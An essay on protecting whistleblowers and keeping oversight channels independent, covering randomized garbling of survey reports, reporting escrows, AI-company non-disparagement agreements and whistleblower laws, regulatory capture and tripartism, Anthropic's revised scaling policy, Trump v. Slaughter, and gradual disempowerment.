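If an employer is much more likely to investigate a manager after a complaint than without one, an investigation practically identifies the informant. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest first lowering the ratio between the two investigation rates until people are willing to complain, and then investigating more while keeping the ratio constant. For instance, an employer could begin by investigating 30% of the managers who receive complaints and 10% of the others, and later move to 60% and 20%, which keeps the ratio at three.

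Ignoring some complaints lets an employer give complainants deniability while investigating fewer innocent people. It may be tolerable to ignore a complaint about padded expenses, but hardly a report that a model helps people make weapons. An employer facing that kind of risk should investigate every serious complaint and pay for more random checks. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019), the published version of the theory, keeps the central warning that an employer who responds too readily to reports will stop receiving them.

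### Adding false reports on purpose

An employer can also give respondents deniability when it collects their answers. It asks everyone the same yes-or-no question, and a computer changes some of the "no" answers to "yes" before anyone sees them. It never changes a "yes." Researchers call this hard garbling.

As an illustration, take 1,000 workers, of whom 100 answer yes to "Has your manager told you to hide a test result?" The system turns 20% of the 900 "no" answers into "yes," which adds 180. The record now shows 280 workers as having reported a problem. If it leaks, the chance that a flagged worker really reported anything is

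$$\frac{100}{100+180} \approx 36\%$$

A manager who punishes everyone on the list will mostly punish people who said nothing. But the employer knows how often the system changes answers, so it can still work out the true rate:

$$\frac{28\% - 20\%}{80\%} = 10\%$$

The employer subtracts the number of false reports it would see if nobody had complained. This removes too many, because the system could add false reports only for the 80% of people who did not complain, so the employer then scales the result up to correct for it.

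This protection makes the estimate somewhat less precise. If the computer decides separately for each of the 1,000 workers, the estimate of 10% could easily be off by three percentage points either way. The employer can reduce this to about one point by choosing exactly 200 workers in advance and recording "yes" for them whatever they answer. But fixing the number within a small team weakens the protection. If the system always marks two people in a team of ten and the record shows three, the manager knows that at least one person complained.

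Survey researchers have used a related method since the 1960s. The respondent privately rolls a die and says "yes" on certain numbers regardless of the truth. The method depends on people following the instructions. Someone who fears the boss will say "no" whatever the die shows, and once everybody does that, a "yes" is incriminating again. A computer adds the false reports even if every worker is too frightened to answer honestly.

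### The garment factories

Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, tried hard garbling at two factories of a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. The company's senior managers had asked for help getting honest feedback from workers. Interviewers from a Bangladeshi university research institute phoned 2,245 workers outside working hours and asked whether their line supervisor had threatened, physically harmed or sexually harassed them in the past year.

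The researchers randomly assigned workers to different versions of the survey. Some answered directly. Others heard that the system would record at least one in five responses as "yes," and answered two questions to check that they had understood. The experiment also tested whether it helped to chat about family and hobbies first, or to leave out questions that identified the worker's team.

| Supervisor's conduct | Reports when asked directly | Added by garbling | Teams with at least one report | Of those teams, share with a second |
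|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 points | 72% | 17% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 4.4 points | 25% | 14% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 4.8 points | 40% | 8% |

Reports of physical harassment rose by 290% and of sexual harassment by 271%. That is four or five more workers in every hundred, which is a large change, though the percentages are so high partly because few people reported anything when asked directly. Neither chatting nor leaving out the team had a clear effect on its own.

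Neither confusion nor the interviewer's promise that it was safe to report seems to explain why garbling increased reports of harassment. To check for confusion, Boudreau and colleagues counted everyone who had got a comprehension question wrong as answering "no" to the harassment questions. Garbling still added nearly four points for each kind of harassment. To check whether the promise had reassured workers, they asked everyone one more sensitive question directly, about supervisors who obstructed requests for leave. Workers in the garbled group were no more likely to say "yes" to it, so they seem to have understood that the protection had ended.

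Nobody could check whether the extra reports were true, and the researchers assumed that workers didn't invent any. The experiment measured what people would tell an outside interviewer who promised to give management only combined results. It didn't test whether the company acted on the reports, or whether workers would keep answering honestly after it did. Still, it's good evidence that some people keep quiet because they fear being identified, and that a fairly simple change can get them to speak.

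The method is better suited to measuring how common a problem is than to judging individuals, since it would be unfair to fire a supervisor over a report that the computer may have added. An AI company could ask all its safety staff every three months whether they knew of a serious risk that managers had kept from the board. If the corrected rate of yes answers rose from 2% to 15%, the board would have good reason to investigate, though it would not know which employees had reported a risk or which managers had hidden one.

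### Waiting for a second complaint

A reporting escrow addresses a different fear, being the only one to complain. An employee leaves a report with a trusted third party, who keeps it sealed until someone else reports the same person or problem. Callisto, a nonprofit, built such a system for reporting sexual assault and harassment. As Dobbin and Kalev describe it, a person can record a time-stamped complaint, decide later whether to file it formally, and learn when somebody else has named the same individual. The time stamp shows that the second person didn't copy the first.

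Two colleagues who both saw a failed safety test might each be willing to report it if the other did. Without an escrow, each has to find out by asking, which is risky if the other is loyal to the manager.

But many people would wait for a match that never comes. In the garment factories, only 8% of the teams with one report of sexual harassment had a second. Boudreau and colleagues conclude that victims are often isolated, and that a rule requiring several complainants would miss most cases. They may be overstating this, because the figures cover about seven workers per team, while the teams averaged about 53. At the 7.7% rate they estimated with garbling, about four people on an average team would have experienced sexual harassment, typically spread between two supervisors. An escrow open to the whole team for several years would probably find more matches than the survey did. It would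 still fail anyone who was the only victim, so people should always be able to release their own reports without a match.

Neither method can hide someone with unique knowledge. Suppose only one engineer at an AI company knows that a vice president deleted a particular result on a particular afternoon. The report is useless without those details, but they identify the engineer. An escrow won't help because there is no second witness, and garbling won't help because it can protect a "yes" but not a paragraph that only one person could have written.

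Routine inspections can help hide this engineer's identity. If a regulator regularly asks every developer for the complete records of a few randomly chosen tests, it can respond to a tip by including the deleted test in a request without revealing the tip. It should ask for everything from that month, not just the file. This won't always work, because the vice president may remember who was in the room. The engineer then needs legal protection that still applies after the company has identified them.

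### What AI employees are allowed to say

Until 2024, OpenAI could impose a heavy financial penalty on departing employees who spoke out. In May of that year, Vox reported that people leaving the company had to sign a promise never to criticize it, or risk losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, expected to give up equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth.

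OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should not have been in its documents. Both may be true, but such a threat can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out. In Hirschman's terms, OpenAI allowed exit but attached a financial penalty to voice afterward. Within days of the report, the company told former employees it was releasing them from the promise, except where both sides had agreed not to criticize each other.

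In June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for an anonymous way to reach company boards, regulators and an independent expert organization. They also asked companies not to punish people who made risk-related information public after other routes had failed.

California's SB 53, which has required large developers to publish safety plans since January 2026, also protects some insiders from punishment. A developer of the most advanced models may not punish certain employees for reporting a problem to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with power over the problem, or use a contract to stop them from reporting it. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law's safety rules, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of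 a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and pass reports to their directors and officers at least every quarter. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This rule is strong because a company can nearly always find something wrong with a person's work once it starts looking. The monthly updates make it harder for a company to quietly drop a report, though simply saying that the review is ongoing would probably satisfy the requirement.

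The main weakness of SB 53's protection is that it covers only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It may not cover a salesperson who learns that the company lied to a regulator, or a contractor who tests models. It also may not cover an engineer who finds that a hiring tool ranks older people lower, since that isn't a catastrophic risk. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report illegal conduct, but much of what worries people about AI isn't clearly illegal. SB 53 also doesn't protect employees who go to a journalist.

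The European Commission's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. Insiders can write anonymously in any official EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. The EU's whistleblower directive was due to cover breaches of the AI Act from August 2, 2026. It protects employees, contractors and former workers, including, in some circumstances, those who go public after the authorities fail to act. But most leading developers employ their researchers mainly in the United States. Researchers there can use the tool, but if they are fired for it, they probably can't rely on European law to get their jobs back.

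The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties, could fill that gap. It would cover both employees and contractors, protect reports about dangers and security weaknesses as well as lawbreaking, and stop employers from using contracts to waive those rights. People who suffered retaliation could go to the Department of Labor and then to court, and could win their job back with double back pay. The bill was still in committee at the end of 2025.

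Even a good law may not change much by itself. Chassang and Padró i Miquel cite research showing that reported retaliation against US federal employees rose between 1980 and 1992, although the laws protecting them had become stricter. A lawsuit takes years, and an employee who wins one may still struggle to find work in an industry with so few large employers. Public money for a lawyer and for living expenses during the case would help more people than another promise against retaliation in a company handbook.

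OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. In the summer of 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven leading developers and found that only OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy in full. Anthropic's safety policy of October 2024 promised a way to report violations anonymously and ruled out non-disparagement terms that would discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns.

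Publishing the policy lets employees compare it with what happens to them, and lets outsiders spot restrictions like OpenAI's old ones. It would be more useful to publish results as well: how many reports came in, how many led to a change, how long they took to resolve, and how many of the people who made them still worked there a year later.

### The case for confidentiality

AI companies have secrets worth keeping, which an auditor or an employee could reveal. Staff may also argue more honestly if they don't expect their half-formed worries to appear in a newspaper. And insiders can be wrong. Someone who sees one alarming test may not know that another team fixed the fault the next day. A manager accused anonymously may also have no fair chance to answer.

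Internal reporting is usually faster. The head of a safety team can delay a launch the same day, while a regulator may need a week to understand the question. So it makes sense to encourage people to report internally first, provided they are free to go outside the company if it doesn't respond by a fixed date. They should be free to do so immediately if the danger is urgent or the person in charge of the channel is involved in the problem.

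An ordinary confidentiality agreement already covers model weights and research methods, so the need to protect them doesn't justify a non-disparagement agreement. A promise not to criticize the company adds protection only for its reputation. Confidentiality agreements can also make an exception for disclosures to regulators, who routinely handle secrets.

OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said the leak was a safety planning document that he had shared with outside researchers for feedback after removing anything sensitive, and that his earlier memo to the board about weak security had contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI denied that raising those concerns had led to it. Outsiders can't tell who was right, which is a good reason for an independent review of any dismissal that comes soon after a safety complaint.

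A company needs records of who opens which file to protect its models from spies, but those records can also expose an insider who reports to a regulator. If a regulator asks about a failed test, the company can look up who had read it, and the list may have only six names. The company could restrict the records to a small security team, bar that team from searching them to identify a regulator's source, and have an outsider check the searches.

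### Project Maven and Project Nimbus

When employees object to something everyone knows about, anonymity matters less and the number of objectors matters more. Google employees have protested against several government contracts, and their protests over Project Maven and Project Nimbus had very different results.

In spring 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. About a dozen resigned. In June, Google told its staff that it wouldn't renew the contract when it expired the following year, and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

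In 2021, Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a roughly $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud services to the Israeli government. Some employees at both companies objected that year in an open letter, most of them anonymously. In April 2024, protesters held sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and California. Google kept the contract and fired about 50 people. It said they had disrupted work, but some of them said they had taken no part.

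Circumstances, rather than how much employees cared, explain the difference between 2018 and 2024. Maven was reportedly worth about $9 million at first, although Google hoped for much more military work to follow. The contract was also due to end soon, so Google could meet the demand by letting it expire. AI researchers were scarce in 2018 and had plenty of other offers, so they could credibly threaten to quit. By 2024, Google had recently laid off about 12,000 people, and employees had more reason to worry about their jobs.

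The Nimbus contract also barred Google from withdrawing its services. Pi and colleagues argue that the protests failed because the demand threatened a core company interest protected by a binding contract, and because the harm was anticipated but had not yet happened. The last reason is less convincing, because the employees who opposed Maven were also objecting mainly to what the technology might do, and they won. The money and the contract explain the difference better, though two cases aren't enough to show how much each mattered.

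Even the Maven protest had limited reach. The Pentagon continued with other suppliers, and in February 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons from its principles. The employees had leverage only over Google's contract, and only while Google needed them more than it needed the work.

Employees would have had a better chance of changing the Nimbus contract before Google signed it. A company could show a staff committee the purpose and exit terms of any sensitive contract before signing, and let the committee object directly to the board. Some customers would dislike this, and the committee would have to keep commercial details secret. But the committee could at least ask for a clause that lets the company withdraw if the customer uses the system to violate human rights. Without one, the company could truthfully answer employees' later objections by saying that it cannot withdraw.

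## Keeping a channel independent over the years

A staff committee that can object to a company's contracts this year may lose its budget next year, or get a chair who wants a promotion. Appeals panels, auditors and regulators face the same risk. Institutions rarely abolish a channel that works, because people would notice, but they can weaken it with ordinary management decisions that each look reasonable.

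### Six levers

| Lever | How an institution can use it | Safeguard | What the safeguard costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | Cut the money, or decide on it again every year | A levy, or a budget fixed for several years | A wasteful body is harder to rein in |
| Appointments | Choose friendly members, or leave seats empty | Several appointing bodies, and stand-ins who fill empty seats automatically | Slower appointments and more disagreement |
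| Removal | Dismiss members who rule against it | Fixed terms, with dismissal only for stated reasons | Lazy or biased members stay too |
| Mandate | Take awkward subjects off the list | A list of duties in law | The law may not keep up with the technology |
| Access | Charge a fee, or stop sharing records | Legal rights to file and to see records | More cases and more security work |
| Delay | Let cases pile up | A deadline after which the case moves to an outside body | Some rushed decisions |

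Vacancies can stop a channel from deciding cases, even if no one rules against the people who use it. The US Merit Systems Protection Board hears appeals from dismissed federal employees, including whistleblowers. From January 2017 to March 2022 it had too few members to decide cases, because presidents were slow to nominate new members and the Senate was slow to confirm them. Nearly 3,800 cases piled up.

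Fees can do similar damage. In 2013 the British government began charging workers up to £1,200 to take an employer to a tribunal, hoping to share the cost with users and discourage weak claims. Claims fell by roughly two-thirds, but the share that succeeded didn't rise, so the fees evidently deterred many people with good cases. The UK Supreme Court struck them down in *R (UNISON) v Lord Chancellor* (2017). The trade union Unison brought the case, which a worker who couldn't afford £1,200 was very unlikely to take that far.

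### Giving a third party real powers

In a 1991 article, *Tripartism*, Ian Ayres, a lawyer and economist, and John Braithwaite, a criminologist, proposed giving groups like Unison a permanent place in regulation. They developed the idea in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). A regulator often gets better results by cooperating with a company than by enforcing every rule to the letter, but the closeness that makes cooperation possible also makes capture easier. Rotating the regulator's staff or limiting their discretion makes both capture and cooperation harder.

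Ayres and Braithwaite propose tripartism, which lets a public-interest group see everything the regulator sees, take part in the regulator's negotiations with the company, and bring the same cases to court as the regulator. The group doesn't have to be selfless. A union can fill this role in workplace safety, and Ayres and Braithwaite suggest that car rental firms might do the same for car quality.

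With hiring software, a union or an older workers' charity would read the full bias audit, sit in on settlement talks with the employer, and sue if the regulator failed to act on a serious violation. Colorado's new law doesn't allow such suits, since only the attorney general can enforce its main duties.

### When capture stops paying

Ayres and Braithwaite build on political scientist John Scholz's game about air pollution. A company can comply in good faith or evade the rules, and the regulator can be flexible or insist on every rule. The table shows the pollution removed in a year and the cost to the company.

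| | Flexible regulator | Strict regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Company complies | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
| Company evades | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

If the company and the regulator dealt with each other only once, the company would save $1 million by evading and the regulator would remove 25 more tons by being strict, whatever the other did. They would end up with 75 tons removed at a cost of $3 million, although both would be better off with the 100 tons at $2 million that compliance and flexibility would bring. But they deal with each other every year, so the regulator can be flexible while the company complies and turn strict when it evades, which leads the company to comply if it cares enough about future years.

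Capture removes the threat. Ayres and Braithwaite represent it as a weight, $\alpha$, that the regulator gives to the company's interests:

$$\text{regulator's payoff} = \alpha \times \text{company's payoff} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{public's payoff}$$

To put both payoffs in dollars, suppose that removing 25 tons is worth $1 million to the public. Punishing an evading company then gains the public $1 million and costs the company $2 million. The regulator will do it only if

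$$(1-\alpha)\times \$1\text{ million} > \alpha\times \$2\text{ million}$$

which means that $\alpha$ must be below one-third. Above that, the company can evade every year and pay $1 million instead of $2 million.

Now add groups that can bring cases themselves. The company has to win over the regulator and every group, because any one of them can sue. If each costs $L$ to win over and there are $N$ groups, capture pays only when

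$$(N+1)\times L < \text{what the company saves}$$

Suppose $L$ is $400,000 a year. Capturing the regulator alone costs the company that much and saves it $1 million. With one group, capture costs $800,000 and is still profitable. With two, it costs $1.2 million, and the company would do better to comply. A company that already faces strict enforcement has more to gain, since capture would cut its costs from $3 million to $1 million. It would take five groups to make that unprofitable.

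So adding a single group may not be enough. But some people can't be won over at any price. Ayres and Braithwaite ask what company would be foolish enough to try to bribe Ralph Nader, the American consumer campaigner.

A little sympathy for the company can be useful. A regulator that gives no weight to the company's costs will be tempted to get 125 tons from a company that is already cooperating, and then the company has no reason to cooperate. In this example, the weight that stops the regulator from doing this is also one-third, so the same degree of sympathy protects both honest companies and cheats. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore rely partly on a professional culture in which colleagues think less of regulators who let cheats off or demand too much from companies that behave well.

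### Who watches the group

A group with these powers is worth capturing, and anyone appointed to watch it could be captured too. Ayres and Braithwaite's solution, contestable guardianship, borrows from the economics of markets with very few sellers. A single airline on a route may keep its fares low if a rival could easily start flying there. Similarly, a group may stay honest if another group could take its seat, or if its own members could vote out its leaders.

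This works only if members can find out what their representatives agreed to, even though most won't check. Braithwaite had headed a federation of Australian consumer groups, where few people read their representatives' reports from government committees. But enough former representatives read them that the federation occasionally replaced a representative.

The difficulty is deciding who awards the seat. Ayres and Braithwaite would have the state, or a council of groups, choose the most suitable group and be ready to replace it if another gains more support. A government could use that power to swap a tough critic for a polite one. The group with the most support may also speak mainly for the better-off, as Selznick found with the farm lobby in the Tennessee Valley. It would be safer to let any group above a certain size bring cases, and to have those groups elect who fills the seat in negotiations.

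Companies worry less about a captured group than about an independent one that fights everything. Some groups gain members and donations from conflict. In a 1991 study of workplace safety enforcement in 34 American states, Scholz found that enforcement prevented fewer injuries where workers were more involved. But the study measured involvement by the number of complaints, and workers may complain more because enforcement is poor.

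Ayres and Braithwaite think shutting groups out makes them more hostile. In the pollution game, a group that can't tell whether the company is complying always does better by demanding strictness, which gets 125 tons instead of 100 if the company complies and 75 instead of 50 if it doesn't. A group that can see the records can save its attacks for companies that cheat, and it would still have to persuade a judge.

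Weakness may be the more common problem. Joseph Rees studied American workplaces where committees of managers and workers took over much of the safety inspection. The committees settled most problems quickly, often without looking up the rules. When the two sides seriously disagreed, managers sometimes decided the matter without giving reasons, and the workers accepted the decision. A group meant to stand up to an AI company will need money for lawyers and technical experts, and some of that money will have to come from the public.

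Ayres and Braithwaite say that their proposal isn't ready to implement and that they haven't worked out its costs. A critic argued in *Self-interest and responsive regulation* that they don't take the subtle influence of interest groups seriously enough. That seems fair, because research grants, friendships and the hope of a job can all change a group's behavior and cost a company far less than $400,000. Still, a company has to win over more people than before, and some of them have a reason to expose the others.

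### The renamed AI institutes

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The government wanted to protect citizens from people who would use AI against them, and presented the change as part of its plan to use AI for economic growth.

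Kyle also said that the institute's work wouldn't change, and that was largely true of its research on the most dangerous capabilities. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million program on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. But in early 2024 the institute had reported that AI systems could produce biased results, and someone who thinks a hiring tool rejected them because of their age now has less reason to expect the institute's help.

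The change to the US institute was more political. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained that censorship and regulation had operated "under the guise of national security." The center would still test models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, under voluntary agreements with developers. It would also assess foreign AI systems and oppose foreign rules it considered burdensome for American companies. That September it published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

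Elected governments are entitled to change priorities, and neither institute ever ruled on individual complaints. But both ministers could change their institute's priorities with an announcement, because neither country's legislature had created the institute or defined its job. A law would have forced a debate first, though it might also have tied the institutes to the risks that seemed important in 2023, and a legislature can write a worse mandate than a minister would. A milder safeguard is to require a body that drops a subject to publish its unfinished findings and say who, if anyone, will take over the work.

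### Anthropic's promise to pause

A company can change its own promises even more easily. In 2023 the AI developer Anthropic published a policy that tied its safety measures to how dangerous its models became. It later described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks acceptable. Most readers took this to mean it would pause if it had to. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0 of the policy, dropped that commitment on February 24.

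Anthropic mainly argues that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would then set the pace. Anthropic (2026) added that tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For example, it had supported a long laboratory study of biological risks, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the study finished. Anthropic also said that the strictest security measures might be impossible without help from governments, which had been slow to act. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead."

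Some conditional promises remain. Anthropic says it will delay a highly capable model if the company clearly leads its competitors but can't make a strong case that the model is safe, or if all its close competitors have strong protections that it hasn't yet matched. It also publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It must get an outside review only if a report covers a model that could roughly double the pace of AI progress and leaves out information readers need to judge the risk.

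Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that they first reacted badly to the change, partly because a real pause would have shown governments how serious the danger was. They became more positive after studying it. A footnote in the old policy had already let Anthropic lower its protections if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones, and they think it's better to admit this than to leave in place a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also value the new reports, though Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out.

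Others were less forgiving. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some of them concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth much. He also cites a Wall Street Journal headline about Anthropic dialing back its commitments. He thinks the headline leaves a lot out but doesn't seem wrong. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without becoming more open in return.

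Anthropic is right that a lone pause might achieve little. But its rivals were already racing in 2023, and a company can use the same argument to drop almost any promise that becomes expensive. If a promise depends on what competitors do, the company should say so prominently from the start.

The procedure for changing the policy is also weak. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that helps choose its members. Anthropic doesn't have to publish a new version until the day it takes effect. It had issued three more versions by May 26. California law requires a large developer to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change to its safety framework, but doesn't stop the developer from weakening the framework. A company could instead promise 90 days' notice before weakening any protection,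 which would give staff, customers and outside groups time to object. The notice period would also delay the correction of a mistaken rule, so the board might need a way to make exceptions and explain them publicly.

### Trump v. Slaughter

Even a law may not protect a watchdog's members from dismissal. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces American consumer protection law, including against companies that misuse AI. In 2023, it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years after its system wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. Congress gave the FTC's five commissioners seven-year terms and allowed the president to dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office."

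In March 2025, President Trump fired the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, saying only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the limits on dismissing commissioners violated the Constitution. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision about the same commission. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that courts had at first applied the 1935 decision broadly to protect members of other boards.

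The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who answers to voters for how officials use that power and so must be able to fire those officials. It also doubted that independence produces neutral experts, since officials who don't fear the president may become more obedient to Congress. Slaughter had argued that independence lets commissioners decide on the merits and the facts, in an interview cited in Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The same report quotes James Burnham, a lawyer who served in both Trump administrations, who doesn't think there is "such a thing as an independent agency."

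The majority has a point about accountability, because voters who want a new policy should be able to get one. But a president who can fire commissioners over policy can also fire one for ruling against a political ally's company. Even if the president never does this, the possibility gives commissioners a reason to be careful in such cases.

The National Law Review reports that the decision left the FTC with two commissioners, both from the president's party, and that it will affect dozens of agencies. The Court did not decide whether the same rule applies to the Federal Reserve or to certain specialized courts. In a separate case the same day, it declined to let Trump fire a Federal Reserve governor (National Constitution Center, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*).

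Congress therefore probably can't use fixed terms to protect the members of a new federal AI regulator that writes rules and brings cases as the FTC does. States still can where their own constitutions allow it, since this case was about the federal government. Congress can also give affected people and groups the right to sue, which doesn't depend on who sits on a commission. But federal courts hear only plaintiffs with a concrete injury, so a charity would normally have to find members whom the system had harmed.

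### What happens if institutions need people less

An institution can ignore a group's lawsuit, a tribunal's order or a vote if nobody can impose consequences for doing so. It usually gives in because it needs something from people. An employer needs their work, and a government needs them to pay taxes and obey most laws without being forced. Abiri points out that this voluntary compliance depends on people accepting that an authority has the right to decide. People who are neither staff nor customers can also withhold cooperation. Cohen and Suzor mention activists in San Francisco who stopped driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their hoods.

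Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could weaken this source of leverage even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. They say economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. As AI becomes cheaper and better at more of the work, competition pushes companies and governments to rely on it, which leaves them less reason to keep people healthy, educated or content. People who lose influence in one area also find it harder to defend it in others. For example, a company that no longer needs many workers can spend its profits on lobbying, and a government that collects most of its taxes from such companies has more reason to listen to them than to voters.

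In a hypothetical case, 1,000 caseworkers at a benefits agency threaten to strike unless it reopens a group of wrongly denied claims. The strike would cost the agency $10 million and reopening the claims would cost $5 million, so it gives in. A few years later, AI can do 80% of the work during a strike. The same strike would now cost $2 million, less than reopening the claims, so the agency refuses. It can do this even though the caseworkers still have the right to strike and care just as much about the claims.

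People can have influence without working, as pensioners do through their votes and shareholders do through their property, but only if officials, police officers and judges keep enforcing those rights. Today a government that wanted to ignore an election would need thousands of people to go along with it, and many might refuse. If AI did most of their work, the government would need fewer of them. Property also protects people unequally, and many of those who depend on benefits own almost nothing.

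AI might also strengthen ordinary people. It can write their appeals, read a regulator's records and help 500 strangers discover that the same system rejected them. If everyone had a capable AI adviser that was loyal to them, groups would be much easier to organize and harder to fool. These advisers would help with the parts of contesting a decision that require knowledge, but they would do less against an institution that understands the complaint and can ignore it without serious consequences. The institution would probably also have better AI than the people complaining.

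Countries that rely on oil revenue offer a rough comparison, because their governments can raise money without taxing most of their citizens. Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that oil wealth was associated with less democratic government. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), followed countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them more authoritarian. Norway was already a strong democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. But even an oil state needs soldiers, teachers and clerks, so we can't infer from its experience what would happen if a government needed hardly any of them.

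If Kulveit and colleagues are even partly right, people will get better terms if they negotiate while institutions still need them. A union bargaining today over how an employer uses AI could give up some of this year's pay rise in exchange for permanent access to the system's error rates and a binding outside appeal. A court could enforce those rights even after the employer no longer needs half the union's members.
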